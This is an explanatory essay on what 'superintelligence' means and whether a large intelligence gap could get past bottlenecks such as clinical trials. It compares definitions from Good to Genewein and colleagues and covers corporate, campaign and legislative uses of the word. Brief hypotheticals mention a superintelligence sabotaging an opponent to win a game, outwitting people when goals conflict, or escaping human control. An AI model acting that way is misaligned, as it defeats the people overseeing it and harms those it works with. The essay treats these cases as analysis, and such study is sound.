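# What "superintelligence" means, and whether a large intelligence gap could get past the bottlenecks on progress

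## What the disagreement is about

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. This definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed it in 1997, and the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed, also uses it. Writers disagree about when such a system might exist, and just as much about what would follow. Some expect that a mind far enough above the human level would transform medicine, industry and war very quickly, because it would find ways around the things that slow people down. Others also expect very large changes, but think the pace would still be limited by how fast experiments, factories and governments can move.

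In a short 2026 post on LessWrong, RobertM, a developer and administrator of the site, argued that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, "probably doesn't believe in superintelligence". This seems strange at first, given how capable Amodei expects AI to become. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the good that AI could do, describes what he calls powerful AI as systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he asked readers to picture 50 million people, each of them "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". Fortune (2026) reported that he thinks such systems could arrive within one to two years and may pose the most serious national security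 threat in a century.

RobertM knew all this, and based his case on what Amodei had said and written since 2013. That year, Amodei sat in as a science adviser on a strategy discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of superintelligence. RobertM thought that a person who took superintelligence seriously would not talk as Amodei did there, on a 2017 panel, or in the essays. He added that several Anthropic employees had confirmed that Amodei was less convinced than they were. He saw no sign that Amodei expected to live to see strong nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) or Dyson spheres (structures around a star that capture its energy). This mattered to him because he thought many people deal with Anthropic on the false assumption that its chief executive shares their picture of the future.

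This is thin evidence about what Amodei privately believes. It consists of old remarks, omissions and paraphrased hearsay, and other readers had other explanations. One suggested that Amodei avoids the subject because talking about superintelligence uses up political capital. Another thought he treats it as a real possibility but outside his own job, since he does not plan to build it. RobertM had considered whether Amodei was dissembling and judged that the essays give roughly his real view. The exchange is more useful for what it revealed about the word "superintelligence".

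### The word and the claim

Several readers replied that a country of geniuses in a datacenter plainly *is* a superintelligence. One of them checked Bostrom's definition, the wiki's and Wiktionary's, and found that all three describe something much smarter than people and none requires godlike powers. This reader suggested saying instead that Amodei expects less impact from superintelligence than RobertM does.

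RobertM wrote in his post that believing in superintelligence means, roughly, believing that the "returns to intelligence past the human level are large", where the returns are extra ways to steer the world, and that people can in practice build a system with that extra intelligence. When a commenter objected that Amodei's geniuses meet this test, RobertM conceded that his wording did not conclusively rule them out, but he insisted that they were not what he meant and declined to define the term further that night. Later in the thread, he explained that he was "sloppily" using the word for a bundle of beliefs. The central one was that vast differences in intelligence "can produce magical-seeming outcomes extremely quickly" by getting around what had looked like fundamental limits on human progress. He said he would gladly use a better name for that idea as well if someone had one.

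The thread had therefore mixed two questions. The first is what "superintelligence" means, which people settle by agreeing on a usage that lets them understand each other. The second is whether a vast gap in intelligence would produce very fast results by getting round the limits that constrain humans. That is a factual question, and its answer doesn't depend on what anyone calls the system.

Writers currently use these terms inconsistently. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which usually means AI at roughly the human level, for the system that Anthropic predicts. The AI-risk commentator Liron Shapira describes Amodei as someone who thinks "the superintelligence singularity is in the next couple years", which is close to the opposite of RobertM's reading. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* also uses the country of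 geniuses to describe what is coming, but agrees with Amodei that intelligence is not magic. It argues that there is no reason to assume in advance that such a system would simply know the recipe for a room-temperature superconductor; the system would have to search for one, as people do. The article therefore applies the word "superintelligence" to Amodei's system but rejects the claim that RobertM includes in the word's meaning, a consistent position that can't be expressed in RobertM's terms.

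"The bypass claim" is shorthand for the stronger idea that a large enough gap in intelligence gives very fast results by getting around limits that would bind humans. Nobody in the thread used the phrase. A commenter in a separate discussion gave a reason to be wary of such shorthand. They said that "believes in superintelligence" had become a tribal marker that combined several separate empirical questions, and that people would do better to spell out the predictions on which they differ. The same concern applies to "the bypass claim", so its parts need stating. It concerns what a gap would do if it existed, so someone can accept it while doubting that anyone will build such a system. It doesn't specify how large the gap must be, so a believer can always answer a disappointing result by saying that the gap was too small. It also requires the system to get around the limits. A system that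 left every limit in place and only wasted less time between them would speed things up without supporting the claim.

### How people can agree on a system and disagree on its effects

Suppose two people accept the same test results for an AI system, which show that it reasons about drug design better than the best chemists and 100 times faster. Suppose also that a new medicine now takes ten years, with two years of thinking and eight of laboratory work, patient trials and approval (these figures are invented). The system would shorten the two years of thinking to about a week. The first person therefore expects the medicine in eight years and a week, a saving of about a fifth. The second expects a system that reasons this well to predict from existing data which molecules will fail and to replace dozens of experiments with a few decisive ones, cutting the eight years to one. Their forecasts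 differ by a factor of nearly eight, even though they agree about every measured ability of the system.

The forecasts differ because of beliefs about things other than the system's abilities: how much existing data reveal about the human body, how much a clever design can get out of one trial, and what a regulator will accept. How well the system could predict trial results from old data is in practice treated as part of the forecast, because nobody can measure that without running the trials. If it were counted as one of the system's abilities, the two would disagree about the system after all.

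For the first person, the trials are a *bottleneck*, an input or step that sets the pace however fast everything else goes. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes a passage in which Amodei gives an example. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little once it has run out of planes. Amodei proposes treating intelligence the same way and asking which other inputs run short when intelligence is abundant.

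More money or greater numbers can relieve some bottlenecks, as when the air force buys more planes. *Serial time*, the time taken by steps that must follow one another, is harder to reduce because the steps can't be done at once. A researcher who wants to know whether a treatment keeps mice alive for three years has to wait three years, however many laboratories work on the question. Institutions have serial time too. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's essay of June 2026, compares them with Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. The difference between these delays matters for the bypass claim because somebody persuasive might get a legislature to change its own procedure, but the only way around the wait for mice to age is to learn the same thing from a different, quicker experiment.

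*Returns to intelligence* are how much more gets achieved, and how much sooner, when the intelligence applied to a task rises and all else stays fixed. Amodei says that these returns diminish, meaning that each further step up in intelligence adds less than the one before. The total can still be enormous if the early steps add a great deal, and Amodei does predict enormous effects. A person can think both that returns past the human level are large and that they diminish, which is part of why RobertM's written definition failed to exclude Amodei.

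In this debate, *intelligence* is the ability to work out what to do, while *power* is the ability to get it done, which also takes money, tools, materials, legal standing and other people's cooperation. A commenter on *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* observed that superhuman skill at chess, even used secretly to cheat in tournaments, would not make anyone a "god emperor". That is true, but chess is a single narrow skill, and a superintelligence by definition has nearly all skills, including persuasion and making money. On the other side, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the Spanish conquistadors as a case in which modest advantages in science, technology and planning gave one group dominance over another. The example is good evidence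 that know-how leads to power, but weaker evidence about intelligence, because, as the same passage notes, the two groups had much the same brains. The Spanish advantage lay in ships, weapons and methods that earlier generations had built up, and the dispute is over how fast a greater intellect could build up its own equivalents.

The usual explanation of how a very large gap would arise is an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, so that capability rises faster and faster. The research organisation Forethought, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, sees "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade. Whether such a loop will happen is a separate question from the bypass claim, which is about progress outside AI research. The loop could run its full course inside datacentres, and the resulting AI might still have to wait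 years for a trial result. If a mind of the same quality came about some other way, the bypass claim would be just as true or false.

### Ceiling, resistance and restraint

A commenter on RobertM's post asked how much of the disagreement was about how high intelligence can go (the ceiling), how much was about how strongly the world inherently resists change, even under very high intelligence (the resistance), and how much was about whether such a system would have the means for radical change and whether those involved would agree to hold back (the restraint). The commenter guessed that Amodei and RobertM differ mainly over the resistance, somewhat over the restraint, and less over the ceiling.

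Amodei's own remarks partly support this. He told the columnist Ross Douthat that the ceiling on intelligence is extremely high in chess or Go, but that the real world has many "limiters", because at some point one has to try things. RobertM allowed that Amodei might accept the possibility of a vastly smarter mind and only doubt that it could achieve strong nanotechnology in less than a couple of decades. Alternatively, RobertM suggested, the doubt might come from a different idea of what "vastly smarter" means.

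That second possibility complicates the breakdown, because beliefs about the ceiling can influence beliefs about the resistance. A person who pictures very many excellent scientists will notice that such scientists spend years waiting for experiments, and will conclude that the resistance is strong. Someone who pictures a mind as far above those scientists as they are above a child may think that most of the waiting comes from poor guesses about what to test. One critic of *Machines of Loving Grace* complained that Amodei seems to assume five to ten years of AIs that are much faster than the smartest humans but only a bit smarter, without arguing that progress would stop there. Amodei had addressed this point in a footnote. He expects AI to help build better AI, but expects the effect on the world to be smaller than people imagine because returns to intelligence diminish. He uses the resistance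 to explain why the ceiling matters less than it seems, so a critic who thinks the resistance is weak will find the footnote unconvincing.

Others doubted that the resistance would hold back even the system Amodei describes. In the 2024 discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter argued that nanotechnology would remove the limit on the rate of experiments, and that even without it, human-like robots would speed up experimentation at least tenfold compared with working through people. A comment under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* held that, for a good enough reasoner, the understanding needed to engineer anything out of atoms "just clicks from a tiny amount of observational data". Someone there asked whether knowing how to do a thing is enough, or whether the system would still need a great deal of material and equipment, and people to build its factories. The first argument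 relies on running experiments faster and the second on needing fewer of them, so evidence against one may not count against the other.

Amodei's call for restraint is about what people should want, but it is the part of his position most easily mistaken for a forecast. He also told Douthat that an AI with no need to care about humans might go to Mars, build automated factories and found its own society. He set this aside because he sees the aim as improving human society, and there is a maximum rate at which that can happen humanely. Taken alone, the passage is compatible with a belief that far faster change is possible, and one commenter read Amodei as believing in superintelligence but preferring not to reshape society with it at speed. RobertM rejected that reading because he did not think anyone could coherently hold both the belief and the preference. He gave no argument for this in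 his reply, but his post suggests one. He wrote there that Amodei's 2017 remarks might come from someone who shared RobertM's idea of superintelligence but had never asked how to reach a safe point and stop there without accidentally crossing a dangerous threshold, or letting someone else cross it. If the bypass claim is true, restraint by one company achieves very little unless every other developer within reach of such a system also holds back.

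## How writers on AI risk define superintelligence

RobertM suggested that he and Amodei might mean different things by "vastly smarter". Published definitions of superintelligence differ enough to make that possible. Anyone who defines the term has to choose whom to compare the machine with, how far ahead it must be and over what range of tasks, and writers on AI risk have chosen very differently. A few, like RobertM, have also included the machine's effects on the world.

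### One machine against the cleverest person

The statistician I. J. Good wrote the definition that later writers most often quote as the origin of the idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This compares the machine with individual people, one activity at a time, so it has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels. Good thought it fairly probable that once people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, so he doesn't seem to have pictured a vast gap between the two.

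Good then argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. This prediction assumes that each improvement doesn't make the next one so much harder that the process dies out. The explosion isn't part of Good's definition, so a machine that met the definition would still be ultraintelligent if the process stalled in this way.

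Good was less careful about the machine's value. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "by definition" worth far more, perhaps a million times as much (one "megakeynes"), although it might do harm instead of good. His definition doesn't support this, because a machine could outdo everybody at every intellectual activity and still add little if the world were short of something other than thinking. RobertM's usage relies on the same inference from ability to effect.

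Like Good, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared superintelligence with individual humans, but he relaxed Good's "all" to "practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He left open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they aren't intellects and they do much worse than one brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

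Bostrom changed the wording in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The introductory site AISafety.info quotes the new version, in which a superintelligence must greatly exceed "the cognitive performance of humans" across "virtually all domains of interest". This version no longer mentions the best human brains, and "humans" could mean typical people, the most gifted ones or people working together. AISafety.info also lists "transformative AI", a term defined by effects. The AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky uses it for AI with at least as big an impact as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, however intelligent it is. Someone can therefore predict enormous change without calling the system superintelligent, although the term leaves open whether the change comes from getting round bottlenecks or from working quickly between them.

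### Faster, more numerous or better in kind

"Much smarter" can cover several kinds of advantage. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge separated two of them in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. For every minute of the masters' time, the prisoner has nearly two years to devise "helpful advice" that would lead to an escape. Vinge called this advantage, an ordinary human mind running faster, *weak superhumanity*. He guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at that speed would be tens of thousands of years of its own.

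*Strong superhumanity* is more than a human-level mind running faster. Vinge said he couldn't describe it precisely, but he offered an analogy: a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without arriving at one human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak kind, which is only faster, and that people would make better guesses about the future by thinking about the strong kind.

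The analogy is persuasive about dogs but may not extend to people. A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, including one that reasons better than the person does, so a better mind could be seen as only a faster one. In practice, the distinction between speed and quality still holds, because working through a large AI system by hand would take far longer than a lifetime, and the person might not understand any of the output.

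Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into three forms. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects, and its overall performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains, according to Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. Today's scientific community still doesn't qualify, but the reason has changed since 1998. It is now excluded because it is one of the systems that a collective superintelligence has to outperform. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*.

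Bostrom argued that the three forms are good at different tasks at first, but that each could eventually bring about the others, so all three could end up able to do the same things. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the book, describes the forms as differing in direct reach but equal in indirect reach. The argument is reasonable but includes no timetable, and a fast human-like mind that needs new hardware to become a better mind must wait for someone to make that hardware.

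The guide also questions whether the collective form adds anything to the speed form. Groups have to divide a task and spend effort on communication, so a single mind with a comparable speed advantage should do at least as well. For example, someone working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once save only a little. Groups bring varied knowledge, but one fast mind could also try varied approaches in turn.

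Whether superintelligence could get past the bottlenecks depends partly on which form of it a writer has in mind. If a researcher must watch mice for three years, thinking a hundred times faster doesn't shorten the experiment, and the wait would feel far longer to the fast mind. A better mind might think of an experiment that gives the answer in a month. A fast mind might also find that experiment by searching through many designs, if ordinary human reasoning is good enough to recognise it.

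### How large the margin must be

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed the widest margin over human intelligence. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he used "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for systems more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He used "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

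The threshold for AI++ depends on how one measures the distance between the mouse and the person. If a hypothetical test gave the mouse 1 point and the person 100, AI++ would begin at 199 points if distance means a difference in scores, or at 10,000 if it means a ratio. No accepted scale of intelligence shows which measure is right. Either way, a machine only slightly better than the best scientists would not qualify.

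Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues defined smaller steps in *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario of how AI might develop. A *superhuman coder* can do the programming work of the best human coders in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A *superhuman AI researcher* meets the same standard across all AI research work, and a *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better at that work than the best human. Although it is called "superintelligent", this last system might be mediocre at law or diplomacy. Only the final stage, *artificial superintelligence*, requires a system to be much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

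Very broad definitions have to deal with tasks that people already do perfectly, since no machine can be much better at those. Yudkowsky and Soares did this in their 2025 book by restricting the comparison to problems where there is substantial room to improve on humans. Their superintelligence is a mind much more capable than any human at almost every such problem of prediction or steering, where steering means choosing actions that bring about a chosen outcome. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, an entry written for the explanatory site Arbital, had reached the same result with a ladder of performance in a single domain:

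- *Optimal:* no improvement is possible.
- *Strongly superhuman:* well ahead of every human.
- *Weakly superhuman:* always ahead of most people, and usually ahead of everyone.
- *Par-human:* about as good as most people, with some strengths and weaknesses.
- *Subhuman:* worse than most people.

A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. Optimal play is enough at noughts and crosses, where a careful human can always force a draw. Yudkowsky added that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real match might sabotage its opponent, because it could act on anything in the room and not only on the board. Sabotage would get round a limit set by the rules of the game, but this doesn't show that a superintelligence could get round a biological limit, such as the time mice take to age.

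### The efficiency test

Yudkowsky also proposed a check on claims about what a superintelligence would do. It is based on a property he calls *instrumental efficiency* relative to humans, which means that people can't point to a better plan that the machine has missed.

To apply the check, start with the machine's goal, written as a quantity U that it tries to make as large as possible. Suppose that the goal is to have as many working vaccines as possible within ten years, and somebody predicts that the machine will test its candidates one after another. Call this plan π₀. A critic then describes another plan that is open to the machine, π₁, in which it tests several candidates at once. Next, compare how much of the goal each plan should achieve on average, given what people know. If it turns out that

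$$E[U \mid \pi_0] < E[U \mid \pi_1],$$

then people should by default reject the prediction that the machine will follow π₀. They shouldn't conclude that it will follow π₁, because there may be a third plan, better than both, that no human has thought of.

A matching test applies to beliefs. Even a superintelligence may be unable to count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly, but a person shouldn't be able to predict that it will guess 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light. The superintelligence would already have taken that into account. Yudkowsky compares this with the stock market, where someone without private information can't expect to know that Microsoft's shares will rise 20% over the next six months.

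The test rules out stories in which a superintelligence fails because of an oversight that an attentive reader could have corrected. It also rules out forecasts of slow progress that assume delays people already know how to avoid, provided the machine would be free to avoid them. If a regulator requires testing the vaccines one at a time, the machine can't test them together, and the original prediction stands.

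A machine can pass this test without being omnipotent, because it only has to do as well as the best plan that people can find. If every possible plan for developing a medicine takes eight years, an efficient machine can take eight years and still pass. It also passes if it finds a plan that takes six months. Yudkowsky warns against taking too much comfort from the existence of limits, noting that a supernova isn't infinitely hot either. The warning is fair, but it includes no estimate of where the limits on medicine or engineering lie, so both sides of the dispute over the bypass claim can accept the test.

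Certifying a real system with this test is also hard. People may have missed a better plan because they didn't look very hard, and they may not know the machine's goal. Efficiency alone doesn't make something superintelligent. A stock exchange is not an intellect, even though share prices come close to efficiency in their narrow field.

### A single scale up to the theoretical limit

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to remove humans from the definition altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they measured an agent by how well it does across every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

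$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, or more precisely its rule for choosing actions, and Υ(π) is its intelligence score. E is the set of all computable environments, and μ is one of them. Each environment includes a task and responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward. The total reward can't exceed 1, and V is the total that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The factor 2 to the power −K(μ) gives simpler environments more weight, so an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe than another counts about a millionth as much.

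*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure as the background for a single scale of intelligence. Its authors, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, include Legg and Hutter. The paper places AGI at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. At the top of the scale is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight at first, updates those weights as it learns, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent can score higher, but no computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approach its score.

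Genewein and colleagues place artificial superintelligence, or ASI, between these points. They define it as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. As a guide, they suggest comparing it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. An ASI would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could meet any standard by building an ASI and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system at but not above expert level in everything would arguably also be a kind of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. They stress that they don't use the score literally, and they don't calculate one for any system.

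The formula doesn't settle the dispute over effects, even though it measures intelligence by success. An agent can have a high average score but only a small advantage in a particular environment, and if an environment gives its reward only after eight years, AIXI has to wait as long as any other agent. The score also doesn't depend on speed. Legg and Hutter count exchanges between agent and environment, and the environment doesn't change until the agent moves, so an agent that makes the same choices a hundred times faster scores the same. Genewein and colleagues list real time among the limits on any ASI, because some experiments can't be simulated precisely enough. They add that such general limits don't help much in predicting whether an ASI could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing.

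The main objection to the measure is that almost none of these computable environments resemble the world people live in. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*, an essay on LessWrong, reports this objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who would judge an agent in the real environment humans face and also count how efficiently it uses resources. The weights make the problem worse because a simple guessing game can count far more than a hospital, so an agent could improve at thousands of such games without getting better at medicine.

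Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism. One remedy they consider is to count only tasks of present or future human interest, or to give those tasks more weight. A strict cut-off would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is the best possible agent, but that loss is acceptable for a debate about medicine, industry and war. However, somebody would have to choose the tasks, which brings back the human judgement that the formula was supposed to replace.

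### The definitions side by side

*Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* also proposes a definition that explicitly includes an effect. The definition depends on whether an AI can outwit people when its goals conflict with theirs. The table lists it with the other definitions.

| Definition | Compared with | Margin | Breadth | Effects on the world included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
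| Good, ultraintelligent machine | Any individual | Far surpasses | All intellectual activities | No |
| Vinge, strong superhumanity | A human-equivalent mind | A difference in kind | Not stated | No |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best individuals | Much smarter | Practically every field | No |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Humans" | Greatly exceeds | Virtually all domains of interest | No |
| Bostrom, collective form | Any existing cognitive system, including organisations | Vastly outstrips | Many very general domains | No |
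| Chalmers, AI++ | The most intelligent human | As far as from mouse to human | Intelligence in general | No |
| Yudkowsky, 2016 | All humans; groups too, for the accuracy of beliefs | Significant, or optimal | All cognitive domains | No, though no human should see a better plan |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Any human | Much more capable | Almost all prediction and steering with room to improve | Partly, since steering means bringing about outcomes |
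| *AI 2027*, final stage | The best human at each task | Much better | Every cognitive task | No |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Tens of thousands of experts | Better, and at least ten times faster | Virtually all tasks | Partly, where the speed depends on outside events |
| *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* | People who oppose it | Enough to win | Whatever winning requires | Yes |

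No writer in the table defines superintelligence as able to get past the bottlenecks on progress. Genewein and colleagues come closest, because their definition includes a tenfold speed requirement. Their wording leaves open whether "virtually all tasks" includes developing a medicine from the first idea to an approved product. If it does, a system can meet the requirement only by shortening the clinical trials as well as the thinking. If the phrase covers only the intellectual part of the work, the trials need not be any faster.

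Few of these definitions compare the machine with humanity as a whole. Bostrom's collective form comes close, because it must surpass existing systems that include the worldwide scientific community. Genewein and colleagues draw their expert group from the entire human population but cap it at about the size of a research field or a large corporation.

### Amodei's geniuses under each definition

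Whether Amodei's powerful AI counts as superintelligence depends partly on whether one judges a single copy or the whole population of a million, each running at 10 to 100 times human speed.

A single copy is already weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense, although it runs far slower than the mind in his example, and it is a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's. If AI research is one of the fields in which it excels, it also fits the first two stages of *AI 2027* almost word for word, because those stages require only the best human's performance, more speed and many copies. In Chalmers's terms it is probably AI+, but it isn't AI++, because few people would say that a system that beats Nobel laureates is as far above them as they are above mice.

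Amodei's 2024 description also falls short of Good's definition, Yudkowsky's and the final stage of *AI 2027*, which all cover every kind of thinking, because it describes superiority only in most relevant fields. This shortfall is in the wording, and it would disappear if the remaining fields proved unimportant or the copies proved good at them too.

Under Bostrom's two general definitions and that of Yudkowsky and Soares, it is unclear whether the AI in Amodei's 2024 essay is superintelligent. Breadth is less of an obstacle under these definitions, because "practically every" and "almost every" allow some gaps, but the essay doesn't specify how much smarter than a Nobel laureate each copy is. In January 2026 Amodei went further, describing each genius as "much more capable" than laureates and statesmen. Including statesmen implies the social skills that Bostrom required. On a natural reading,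 such a system meets Bostrom's 1998 definition. It could still fall short of his quality superintelligence or Vinge's strong superhumanity if "much more capable" means much more productive rather than having a better mind.

The whole population of copies could reasonably be called a collective superintelligence. A million copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed do as much thinking each year as 10 to 100 million people, which is more than all the world's researchers do, and each copy is exceptionally capable. Whether the population would "vastly outstrip" existing science depends on how well the copies coordinate and how much of their work is redundant.

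Suppose the group of experts that an ASI must outperform in *From AGI to ASI* has 30,000 members. In ten years, they do 300,000 years of work. The geniuses have one calendar year, in which they can do at least 10 million years of work, over thirty times as much. Their advantage is smaller when each thought must build on the one before. In that year, a copy gets ten years of consecutive thinking if it runs at ten times human speed, the same as each expert gets, and a hundred years if it runs at a hundred times human speed. So the geniuses should outperform the experts on problems that consist mostly of thought, comfortably at the higher speed. If a problem includes a four-year patient trial, they can't finish within the year unless they find a way around the trial. Whether they count as an ASI on such problems depends on whether greater intelligence can get past bottlenecks like this.

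This explains much of the argument under RobertM's post. Bostrom's definition, read generously, supports the readers who said that a country of geniuses is plainly a superintelligence. RobertM seems to have pictured something closer to strong superhumanity or AI++. But even AI++ describes only the size of the gap, and RobertM's central belief was about what an AI that far ahead would achieve.

### Whether uneven abilities spoil the threshold

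All of these definitions treat "smarter" as if a system's abilities rose together, but real AI systems have very uneven abilities. AISafety.info expects AI to become vastly superhuman at some important tasks before it reaches human level at all of them. Genewein and colleagues describe how AI has produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in a form that a computer can check, while current models still have clear weaknesses in continual learning and robust planning. A critic can reasonably ask what a single threshold would mean for such systems. Whether one of them is superhuman in "practically every field" depends on how one divides up the fields, since mathematics could count as one field or as fifty.

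In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) accounts for uneven abilities by rating systems on ten axes, including planning, memory and generality, and combining the ratings with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies scores where an ordinary average adds them. With equal weights, a system that scores 1 on nine axes and 0.01 on the tenth has an ordinary average of 0.90 but a geometric mean of only 0.63, and a zero on any axis would bring the total to zero. This prevents great strength in one area from hiding a serious weakness in another. But the total is a poor measure of how far above people a system is, because Chojecki caps every axis at 1 and suggests setting the top at something like the performance of an expert team. A system slightly better than the team and one vastly better can therefore get the same mark. The choice of axes and weights is also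 a matter of judgement.

A better reply is that superiority in everything is sufficient for the consequences people worry about, but not necessary. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* gives the example of a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything except fine cooking. This machine doesn't meet Good's definition, but it could still cure cancer or conquer the Earth. Weaknesses that don't affect the outcome can therefore be ignored. In a related argument, Genewein and colleagues say that a continuous scale needs no exact threshold as long as ASI is clearly above AGI.

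That reply keeps the word usable for clear cases, but "when will superintelligence arrive?" is still an imprecise question, because a system with uneven abilities could spend years at a level where reasonable people disagree about whether it qualifies. It also means that the abilities that matter depend on the task. For the medicine that takes two years of thinking and eight of trials, a forecaster needs to know how well a system can predict which molecules will fail, design an informative trial and notice when its own model of the body is wrong. If the system is seriously weak at any one of these, the trials could still take almost eight years, even if it meets most of the definitions in the table.

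## How companies, campaigners and governments use the word

Bostrom, Good and the other writers in the table wanted a word for a kind of mind. Companies, campaigners and governments have since used it for other purposes, such as attracting researchers, drafting a criminal law or improving AI's public image. By the end of 2026, the word could mean anything from a program that recommends films to a system cleverer than all of humanity combined, depending on the speaker.

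### Companies and their goals

A company can use the word "superintelligence" to attract researchers and investors without saying how it would know it had succeeded. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, gave investors a strict definition: AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". Read literally, this excludes any system that is worse than people at even one kind of thinking, as Good's definition does. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter he published the same day, he promised everyone an AI that helps them reach their goals, create things and be a better friend. That is a much less demanding standard, because an assistant with serious gaps in its abilities could do those things for many people. The word "personal" describes who would direct the system and doesn't specify how capable it would be.

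In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, which describes the goal as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities" that always serve people. He preferred systems that work within limits and tend to specialise. One of his examples is a medical system with expert-level skill at diagnosis. That system would fit his description but not Bostrom's, since it would cover one field and need only match the experts in it. It is also difficult to check that an AI will always serve people, because good behaviour so far doesn't prove that it will continue.

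OpenAI has defined superintelligence by comparison with AGI. In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), its leaders described future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", and the company's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A superintelligent system would have to exceed that standard by a wide margin, although OpenAI didn't specify how wide. The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Even if he was right, a system that only just qualifies as AGI isn't superintelligent in OpenAI's sense.

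### The petition and Tegmark's test

Campaigners need a threshold that people with very different views of AI can agree on. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which it described as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This threshold is high enough that someone can sign the statement and still want chatbots, medical AI and perhaps even AGI to go ahead.

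The prohibition on developing superintelligence would also last only until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes this demand, which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported.

"All humans" could mean each person separately or everybody working together. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, has used the second meaning, which sets a much harder test. A machine could out-think every engineer at an aircraft maker and still be worse than the company at designing and building a modern airliner, which no individual could do alone. Tegmark's test suits a warning about loss of control, because people may be unable to stop a system that outperforms all of them combined. It is less suitable as the threshold for a ban,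 because a government that waited until a machine met it would already have allowed machines that outperform every individual.

### What a ban has to define

A forecaster can predict superintelligence by 2035 without settling the borderline cases, because the prediction may still be useful and carries no legal penalties. A ban, however, needs a threshold that developers can recognise before they cross it. Its drafters also have to decide which acts are illegal, who judges whether a system qualifies, and how to treat a system that falls just short but that somebody could easily upgrade.

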